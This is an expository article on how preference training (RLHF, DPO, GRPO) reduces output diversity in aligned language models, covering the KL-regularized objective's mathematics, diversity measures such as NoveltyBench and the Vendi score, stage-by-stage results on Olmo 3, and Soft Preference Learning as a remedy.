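# Restoring output diversity in aligned language models while keeping their helpfulness

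## How preference training narrows a model's answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and draws one for each request. Output diversity is the variety among those draws. A base model, which has only been pretrained on large amounts of text, gives varied answers but is hard to use. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions with good replies and then on human judgments about which of two replies is better. The resulting aligned model is much more helpful, but it tends to give nearly the same answer every time. Researchers call this change diversity loss, or mode collapse when it is severe.

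West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to pick an integer uniformly at random between 0 and 10, and collected 1,500 usable replies from each. The base model's replies were fairly even, with a slight lean towards 7. All four aligned versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own, Llama-Instruct, gave it most of the time. The aligned versions' replies were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base model's, as measured by the chi-squared statistic.

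Besides having the models pick integers, West and Potts had them play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see the probabilities of their next move. Per 100 rounds, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more than it won, while Llama-Instruct at the same size lost 50 more than it won.

The benefit of alignment is just as easy to see. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts a large Llama 3.1 base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3, an aligned model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

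Some of the lost variety may matter little, since a question with one true answer doesn't need many different replies. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares ten replies per question from the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The ten replies fell into an average of 9.26 distinct groups for the base model and 3.58 for the aligned one. Based on a reading of samples, the paper interprets the base model's variety as real diversity of knowledge. The grouping alone can't show this, because it relies on shared pairs of words and can count a rewording as a new answer.

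### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A few draws affect the answer far more than the rest. In a metaphor that begins "Time is a", most of the content depends on the next word, and if that word is "river", the rest of the sentence will be about water.

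Temperature, written T, is the usual control on sampling. The software divides every score by T before computing the probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and higher values flatten the distribution. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. Top-p sampling at 0.9, for instance, draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

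### From base model to aligned model

A base model continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if completing a quiz sheet. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to reply. The model trains on instructions paired with good replies, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining but computed only on the reply tokens. A chat template wraps each message in special markers that distinguish the user's turns from the model's. According to Lambert, the standard recipe around the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 used about 10,000 examples for SFT, and Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them synthetic.

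Next comes the reward model. Raters look at two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. A second language model, altered so that its output is a single number, then learns scores that fit the raters' picks. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

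If answers A and B have equal scores, raters would split evenly between them. If A scores 0.5 higher, about 62 raters in 100 would choose A and 38 would choose B, a mild preference for A.

Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. The model, now called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process, together with the collection of human comparisons, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, a policy trained hard enough against it will learn to produce answers that score well but serve people badly. Developers guard against this by penalizing the policy for drifting too far from the reference model, a fixed earlier copy usually taken right after SFT.

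### The objective and its optimum

Write y for an answer, π for the policy, π_ref for the reference model and r(y) for the reward. For a given prompt, the aim is to find the policy that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[r(y)] is the average reward of the policy's answers. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), again over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the policy puts weight on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number β sets the price of that drift.

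Without the KL penalty, diversity has no value in the training objective. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that a policy with all its probability on the highest-scoring answer is then optimal, even if other answers tie for the top score. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes it.

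With the penalty in place, the optimum has an exact form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Add a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, differentiate with respect to the probability of a single answer, and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β × (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

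π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer starts from its probability under the reference model and gets a multiplier that grows exponentially with its reward.

Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another cancels Z, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on that ratio. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and raters prefer A 62% of the time, so the reward model scores A higher by 0.5. If β is 0.1, A is exp(0.5/0.1) = exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as B at the optimum.

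Smaller values of β make this much worse. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10^43 times as likely. Larger values reduce the effect, and at β = 1 the gap of 0.5 gives odds of 1.65 to 1, the same as the raters' 62 to 38 split. But a large β also keeps the policy close to the reference model and its weaker answers, so developers cannot raise it freely, as Lanchantin and colleagues note.

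Under this formula, two answers that earn the same reward get the same multiplier, so the policy keeps the ratio they had in the reference model. If the reference model writes one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, equally rewarded one, the policy will too, whatever the value of β. Where both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues work through a case where a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and an answer about seven times rarer has a reward of 1.0. The optimal policy favours the common answer when β is above roughly 0.13 and the better one when β is below that.

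The 148-to-1 ratio is the optimum that training pushes towards. Real training takes a limited number of steps and may stop well short of it, so a particular model may show a milder ratio. But collapse is not just an accident of poor optimization or too little data, because even a perfect optimizer would produce it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same optimum but needs no separate reward model. Rearranging the formula shows that an answer's reward equals β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, so the policy can serve as its own reward model. Training needs only pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The loss falls when the policy raises the chosen answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the rejected one's. DPO also narrows the model's answers. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a Llama model with DPO to invent random personas, diversity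 fell, and it fell further when the training pairs came from the model's own latest output.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a variant of the reinforcement learning step that samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores them, and makes those above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Developers use it heavily in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and the reward is 1 or 0. Some of these runs drop the KL penalty. The exact formula then no longer applies, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, but learning from the policy's own samples still tends to keep the model near its starting point.

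### Why a higher temperature is a poor cure

If training sharpens the distribution, raising the sampling temperature can flatten it again without retraining, and many services offer the setting. But temperature applies to every token alike, so raising it to get more varied metaphors also makes wrong word endings more likely.

Raising the temperature (T) adds errors faster than it adds variety. Suppose the right token has a probability of 99% and a hundred wrong tokens share the remaining 1%. At T = 2, the right token's probability falls to about 50%. A sentence with twenty such tokens contains no wrong tokens 82% of the time at T = 1, 40% of the time at T = 1.2, and about once in a million tries at T = 2. If answers A and B from the earlier example were single tokens, T = 2 would reduce the odds between them only from 148:1 to 12:1.

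In experiments, changing the sampling temperature has not removed this narrowing. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a small Llama model to write metaphors on five topics and measured how often the most common image for each topic appeared. That share averaged 39% at T = 1 and 28% at T = 1.2, and each topic's most common image stayed the same. In the persona task of Lanchantin and colleagues, the standard Llama model named more than a tenth of its characters Astrid, and changing the temperature did not solve the problem because quality dropped sharply. West and Potts found that the skew in random integers persisted after they adjusted for temperature.

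Discarding unlikely tokens keeps text readable at high temperatures, but it also removes some of the added variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected fifty answers per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts at a temperature of 2.0, using min-p, a filter that discards any token far less likely than the top one. About 61% of answer pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity of meaning, where 1 means identical. But in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with truly different ideas also score above 0.8, because they respond to the same prompt. They also suspect that min-p adds no diversity. If so, the result would reflect the limits of min-p more than those of sampling in general.

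### Narrowing from other sources

The reward formula explains only part of the lost diversity, because much of the narrowing happens before training uses any reward. Fortier and colleagues measured open models after each stage of training and found that their answers were already strikingly similar after SFT. To find out why, they fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model on about a thousand examples, thirty of which showed what a metaphor should look like but covered none of the five test topics. This was enough to make the model clearly favour certain metaphors on four of those topics. They then tried to teach it a new favourite by adding a training example that compared time to a sandwich. One copy had no effect, and "river" remained the most common image for time. The model adopted the sandwich metaphor only when the training data included five to seven copies.

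So the favourites seem to come from pretraining, and the base model's behaviour supports this. When it was simply asked to complete a metaphor about time, its answers ranged from rubber bands to worms. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same request, 87% of its metaphors were rivers. *The Alignment Tax* attributes the narrowing to alignment rather than pretraining because the base model's replies were varied, but those replies were generated without any such opening line. Fortier and colleagues tested only one kind of task on small models, so their account may not apply more widely. Where it holds, the problem with the objective is worse, because the formula carries forward reference probabilities that are already lopsided.

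Schaeffer and colleagues found the same favourite in recent commercial and open models. Of the 750 metaphors for time they gathered from fifteen models, 80.5% used a river. They warn, however, that time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried.

Fine-tuning data also affects diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared two branches of Olmo 3, an open model family, that went through the same sequence of training methods on different data. The branch trained on reasoning from only two teacher models lost most of its variety during SFT, while the branch with broader data lost more of its variety later. They also cite evidence that chat templates alone reduce diversity. Human preferences may contribute too. In the poetry contest that West and Potts ran with human judges, aligned models' poems were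 more pleasant but less original, and raters' preference for familiar-sounding text, known as typicality bias, may skew the comparisons used in preference training towards obvious answers.

### Where a remedy can act

Researchers can intervene on each of these causes. They can change the objective so that its optimum spreads probability over many good answers. They can also keep the objective and change the training signal, by choosing rarer answers as the preferred examples or adding a reward bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. They can change the reward model, since a single score per answer doesn't show that 38 raters preferred the other one. They can improve the data by including several valid answers to a prompt in the right proportions. After training, a user can reword the prompt to ask for a range of answers, and whoever runs the model can change the decoding,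 for example by mixing in the base model's probabilities at each token.

Who can use a remedy depends on where it acts. Changing the objective, signal, reward model or data requires the model's weights and the computing power to train it. Decoding methods require token probabilities, often from two models at once. Prompting requires only the ability to send the model text, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably raised the diversity they measured. Jiang and colleagues consider methods that act after training an important part of the solution, but argue that relying on them alone leaves users to choose and configure them, whereas changes to training can preserve diversity by default.

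## Measuring diversity and deciding which losses matter

Researchers measure diversity by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing their wording, meaning or correctness. A model's answers may be more diverse by one measure and less diverse by another. When Karouzos and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3 on story writing, the fully trained reasoning model used far more varied wording than the base model, but its stories were much more similar in meaning. A claim that a method restores diversity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of diversity increased and how quality changed.

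### Variety in wording and in meaning

The measures that need the least compute count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The replies "time is a river" and "time is a thief" together contain six two-word runs, but only four different ones, because "time is" and "is a" occur in both. Their distinct n-gram score for n = 2 is therefore 4/6, or 0.67. Longer texts repeat more n-grams, which lowers this ratio. To correct for length, Karouzos and colleagues divide the number of different n-grams by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would produce in a text of the same size, then average over n from 1 to 5.

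These scores measure only lexical diversity. "Time is a river" and "a stream is what time resembles" share no two-word sequence, so they score the maximum of 1.0 even though they express the same idea. Two strings of random words would usually score 1.0 as well.

Researchers compare meanings with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when their directions match and near 0 when their directions are unrelated. Mean embedding distance is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. If three answers have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.7 and the distance is 0.3.

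The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It runs from 1, when all K answers are identical, to K, when they have nothing in common. To compute it, researchers put the similarities in a K-by-K table, divide every entry by K, find the table's eigenvalues λ (which add up to one) and take

exp(−Σ λ log λ)

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a Vendi score of 1.38. Because both measures use the same similarities, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

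Embeddings match human judgment only loosely. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate how alike 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and in form (how an answer is written and laid out). Whole-answer embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings for meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61. Embedding similarity had no significant correlation with the ratings for form, which were mostly associated with length and the use of lists and headers.

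### Counting distinct answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures how many different answers a model gives to the same prompt. It has 1,100 prompts that invite varied replies. The researchers wrote 100 of them, such as "Roll a make-believe 20-sided die", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They treat two replies as equivalent if someone who has read one would gain nothing from the other, so a story retold with new character names counts as the same story. They labelled 1,100 pairs of replies by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to do the labelling. The main text reports that the model agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs, but the appendix gives 71%.

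The software sorts ten replies to a prompt into groups, one reply at a time. It compares each reply with a random member of every existing group, puts it in the first group that matches, and starts a new group if none does. The number of groups is the score, called distinct-10. A model that answers "river" nine times and "thief" once scores 2, and so does a model that gives each answer five times. The Vendi score distinguishes these models. If the two answers had nothing in common, it would be 1.38 for the first model and 2 for the second.

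NoveltyBench also has a utility score, which takes quality into account. A reward model's score, converted to a scale of 1 to 10, rates each reply, and repeats earn nothing. Later replies count for less, because the benchmark assumes that a user asks for another one with probability p = 0.8 each time:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × u_i

Here k is the number of replies, u_i is the rating of reply i, and the sum includes only replies that start a new group. Ten different replies, each rated 8, have a utility of 8, while ten versions of one reply with the same rating have a utility of 1.8.

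When the valid answers form a known list, researchers can measure coverage, the share of the list that appears in a fixed number of samples. If fifty requests for a US state produce twelve different states, coverage is 24%. Fifty uniform random draws would cover only about 64% of the states on average, because some states would repeat, so 64% is a fairer standard than 100%.

For tasks with checkable answers, the usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose model A always solves one of two problems and never the other, while model B solves each problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts, A stays at 50% and B reaches 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. Researchers usually draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k for that problem as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items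 from n. Four correct samples out of sixteen give a pass@4 of 73%. Pass@k measures useful variety only indirectly, since B's successes on a problem could all be the same solution.

### Why quality has to enter the comparison

Most of these measures ignore quality, so incoherent answers can score as diverse because they differ greatly from one another. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), models' answers were more alike than people's in almost every language and pairing of model families. All eight exceptions involved Gemma-3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, two very small models whose output outside English was often incoherent. The paper attributes these exceptions to generation failure rather than diversity.

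The same problem shows up within NoveltyBench. Llama-3.2-1B gave the most distinct answers of the twenty models, 6.74 out of ten, but its utility was only 2.81. GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers and had a higher utility, 3.27. Small size alone doesn't explain Llama's low utility, because Gemma 2 2B, another small model, had the highest utility, 4.63, with 5.66 distinct answers.

Raising the temperature can also increase diversity, so a gain in diversity with an unknown loss of quality is not evidence that a remedy works. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, measured both properties on open-ended prompts. Llama-3-8B's base model gave 8.13 distinct answers out of ten with an average reward of 1.28, while the aligned version gave 2.58 with an average reward of 7.62. Neither model is better on both measures, and each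 pair of numbers depends on the sampling settings.

A fair test varies those settings and plots the resulting quality and diversity as a curve for each method. A new method is better wherever its curve shows more diversity than the old method's at the same quality. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much quality the user needs. Wang and colleagues also summarize whole curves with two scores, dominance and coverage. Their coverage is the area under a curve rather than the share of an answer list. When an experiment reports only one setting per method, the next best option is to compare models of equal quality.

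### The Artificial Hivemind and newer models

Jiang and colleagues use the name Artificial Hivemind both for one model repeating itself and for different models giving similar answers. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 open-ended requests. In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the paper describes the results as two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers.

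Schaeffer and colleagues obtained a related set of the original replies, from 43 models, and found rivers in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. Rivers also dominated in their own sample of newer models, where the rarer images came largely from replies that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 replies that gave only one, the effective number of images was 1.86. The concentration is therefore real, but "two clusters" describes it poorly because rivers are so much more common than weaving.

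The size of the effect is harder to establish. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median of about 0.11. Against that baseline, almost any two answers to the same prompt look alike. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, which have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded the 0.8 threshold two to three times as often as these pairs did, so some excess similarity remains. Nobody has yet collected human answers to the same prompts, so we don't know how much of this excess is specific to models.

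Most published NoveltyBench scores are for older models. Entries on NoveltyBench's *Leaderboard* for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from March 2025. Their distinct-10 scores are exactly 1 higher than in the NoveltyBench paper, so the two sets should not be mixed. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), which compiles creativity scores, has no NoveltyBench or Hivemind figure for Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

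Qiu and colleagues tested 18 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4-Nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, collecting at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 Infinity-Chat prompts. They also compared releases from 2024 to 2026 in five open model families, using 25 measures of content and form. In newer releases, answers from the same model were more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models were less alike on 14 of 21 such measures.

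*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured diversity without embeddings by asking for one-word answers. The study put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. When asked only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data.

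Parikh also scored how unusual each model's answers were compared with those of all the other models. The scores are in bits, and each additional bit means an answer is half as common. Answers from GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became less unusual over successive releases. Claude models' scores also fell, to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest of any model, but Sonnet 5.5 was back at 1.98. A model can give unusual answers without giving diverse ones. For example, when asked to name a cheese, most models said cheddar, while Claude Fable 5 said gouda in all eight runs.

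### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Both Qiu and colleagues and Parikh also traced some open models through their stages of training. In Parikh's one-word test, SFT moved models further towards the answers that most models give than any other stage did. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much diversity each stage removed from Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint, or saved copy, after every stage. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt they drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6. This is below the temperature recommended for the base model, but it lowered the base model's embedding distance by only 11%.

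One checkpoint was the base model. Three came from the Think branch, which was trained on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning from two teacher models. Another three came from the Instruct branch, which was trained on broader data to answer directly. Both branches went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The other six checkpoints, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

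The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

By the Vendi score, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 different ones, while the finished Think and Instruct models' answers amounted to about 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the Think model's 16 answers amounted to only 1.3.

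The contrast between the lines doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model. That Think model had already lost most of its diversity, and Instruct's SFT restored a median of 40% of the loss. Broader data may explain that recovery, but further training of any kind might have had the same effect. The lines also ended with nearly the same diversity, so better data may slow the loss without preventing it.

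The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their variety but were much less accurate than Instruct and Think. On GSM8K, they solved 50% to 61% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The base model solved 56%, so most of these runs kept their variety largely because they changed the model little. A judging model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. One longer run, rewarded for working code, did improve at programming, from 1.6% to 66.5% on the HumanEval test.

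Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering itself caused the loss of diversity. They inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of the Think models' replies, which made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. They concluded that diversity did not recover on any task and that training had built the narrowing into the weights.

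The paper's own results for summaries don't quite fit that conclusion. On Reddit posts, embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose on two sets of news articles but changed little on most other tasks. Much of the added variety in the summaries may be unwanted, since the Reddit summaries beat the reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%.

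This experiment tested whether a model trained to reason becomes more varied when it must answer without reasoning, which it had not done in training. The experiment did not test how the same teachers' answers would have affected a model that never learned to write out its reasoning. It also did not measure variety in the reasoning itself. The researchers removed all reasoning text before comparing answers, so a model that reached one answer by many routes would still count as collapsed.

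With its reasoning turned off, the Think model solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, the same as the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics, so the two could be compared at equal quality. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as far apart as the Think model's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the Think model's by 7.

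### Removing errors and narrowing good answers

A model that stops making mistakes becomes less diverse by every measure above. If a base model answers a sum with 12, 15, 9 and 12, and the aligned model correctly answers 12 all four times, diversity falls but the user loses only wrong answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the reported loss is quality control of this sort. Diversity is also harder to judge in longer replies, because a reply that lists five metaphors gives the user more choice than one metaphor does, but ten such lists may all look alike.

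Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance over all 16 answers and again over only the correct ones, to separate diversity lost by removing errors from true narrowing. True narrowing is the share of the overall fall in distance that also appears among correct answers. They report 83% on IFEval (which tests whether models follow instructions such as a required format), 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on the programming test MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval.

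The 38% figure for MBPP is doubtful. In the paper's table of averages, the distance over all answers falls from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.202. Among correct answers, it falls from 0.196 to 0.064, a drop of 0.132, which is 65% of the total drop. The same calculation for Instruct gives 62%, leaving 38%, so the reported figure may be the share due to removed errors.

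A comparison of the programs' structure supports the higher figure. On a scale where 0 means identical, correct MBPP programs from the base model differed by 0.93, and those from the final Think model by 0.59. On HumanEval, the difference fell only from 0.59 to 0.53. However, the base model solved only 14% of HumanEval problems within 16 attempts, so its correct programs come from a small and probably easy subset.

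So quality control explains nearly all of the loss on one task and little of it on another. True narrowing also makes repeated attempts less useful, because the attempts are too alike. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but improved the Think model's by only 0.4 percentage points, though Think was still far more accurate, at 93%. On HumanEval, Think beat Instruct on single attempts, 87.7% to 81.2%, but with 16 attempts Instruct did better, 98.2% to 95.7%.

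### How much variety a task needs

Losing variety is not always a problem, even when the lost answers were good. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Output Homogenization Is Task Dependent* that the right amount of variety depends on the task. A mathematics problem should have one final answer, though several ways of reaching it may be useful. A request for a story calls for different plots, not just different wording of the same plot.

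It is sometimes unclear whether a model should vary its answers. Zhang and colleagues contrast a request to roll a die, where repetition is plainly wrong, with the question of which car to buy. One person would probably recommend the same car every time, while a crowd would name many. Users may want either behavior from a model, and NoveltyBench can't show which they want. Consistency matters more for medical or legal questions, but a model that always gives the same opinion also pushes everyone who asks toward one view.

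The Olmo 3 results suggest where restoring diversity would be most valuable. In story writing, a judging model preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, yet the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to 2.6. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, both the Think and Instruct lines lost 78% of their embedding distance. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures can't identify which views disappeared. The spread of a model's answers, wide or narrow, doesn't show whether they include every viewpoint that matters.

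A narrow default also matters less if a user can easily override it. A model that usually suggests recipes with meat is still useful to a vegan if it switches to vegan recipes when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training also damages the ability to follow such requests. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism, and then asked for answers from each side.

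The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. Most of these failures occurred because the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and only a small share were refusals. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default largely unchanged. The experiments show that a model's default answers are separate from its ability to give others, and that sampling repeated answers to a neutral prompt measures only the default. They don't show how much of this ability commercial models have lost, because they pushed models much harder in one direction than ordinary training would.

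## Changing the penalty that ties the model to its reference

Researchers have proposed several changes to the training objective so that a model that optimizes it no longer concentrates on one of several good answers. Some changes give diversity its own weight, some measure the distance from the reference model differently, and others adjust the rewards. Most don't require a separate judgment of which answers differ.

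### Two goals in one penalty

The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) × log π(y), measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. It is zero when the policy always gives the same answer and highest when all answers are equally likely. Expanding the logarithm in the KL divergence shows that the penalty contains this entropy:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) × log π_ref(y)

The penalty thus rewards variety, through its entropy term, and answers that are likely under the reference model. These goals conflict, because without the entropy term the policy would best satisfy the penalty by always giving the reference model's most likely answer. Both terms have the same weight, β, so a developer who raises β to get more variety also ties the policy more closely to the reference model.

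Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the two terms separate weights. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), maximizes

E[r(y)] + α × H(π) + β × Σ π(y) × log π_ref(y)

Here α sets the value of variety, and β sets only the pull towards the reference model's likely answers. As with the ordinary objective, differentiating with respect to the probability of one answer and adding a multiplier λ gives

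r(y) − α × (log π(y) + 1) + β × log π_ref(y) + λ = 0

and therefore

π(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α) / Z

Setting α = β restores the ordinary optimum. Raising α above β weakens the influence of the reward and of the reference model by the same factor.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model is flat, meaning it gives both equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is then log 4, so the optimal odds of A over B are 4^(1/α) to 1. β is 0.1 throughout the table.

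| α | Odds of A over B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary objective) | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Doubling α barely helps the minority here, since B still appears in only about one in a thousand answers. It helps more when raters are nearly indifferent. If 55% prefer A, the ordinary objective produces A 88% of the time, and setting α to 0.2 lowers that to 73%.

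At α = 1 the policy matches the raters exactly only because the reference model gives the answers equal probability. If the reference model favoured one answer by 9 to 1, A's share would be 83% or 76%, depending on which answer that was.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same split of the penalty to argue that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability at the optimum. Some probability does remain, but in the 80/20 example the ordinary objective gives B only about a one-in-a-million chance, so users would almost never see it.

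SPL also has a version that works like DPO. Solving the optimum for the reward gives r(y) = α × log π(y) − β × log π_ref(y), plus a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ(α × log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − β × log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). A larger α lets the policy fit the same preference with a smaller gap between the two probabilities. Training needs the same data as DPO and about the same computation. But α is fixed during training, so a developer who wants a different level of variety has to train again.

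### A temperature for whole answers

SPL's optimum is the DPO optimum with each answer's probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature on whole answers instead of tokens, and Slocum and colleagues call it the global temperature. Unlike token temperature, it can't change which answers are more likely than others.

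For example, suppose an answer is equally likely to open with X or Y. After X, one continuation has a probability of 90%, and a hundred others share the remaining 10%. After Y, one continuation has 80%, and a single alternative has 20%. The main X answer then has a probability of 45%, and the main Y answer has 40%. A token temperature of 2 changes these to 12% and 33%, which reverses their order, because the hundred rare continuations take probability only from the main X answer. With a global temperature of 2, the main X answer remains more likely, at 17% to 16%.

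Slocum and colleagues credit the global temperature with keeping SPL's text coherent, but the formula alone can't explain that coherence. In the example, the hundred rare continuations together rise from 5% of answers to 38% under the token temperature and to 58% under the global one. If they were nonsense, the global temperature would produce more of it. A likelier explanation is that SPL trains on pairs of complete, readable answers and stops well before the policy reaches its optimum, so the policy has little chance to learn nonsense.

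### What SPL achieved on Mistral-7B

For general chat, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences with β = 0.1 and global temperatures from 1 to 11. They plotted quality against diversity for each pairing of three quality measures and three diversity measures. SPL beat DPO with token temperature in all nine combinations. When DPO could also discard unlikely tokens with top-p, top-k or min-p sampling, SPL was ahead in six of the nine.

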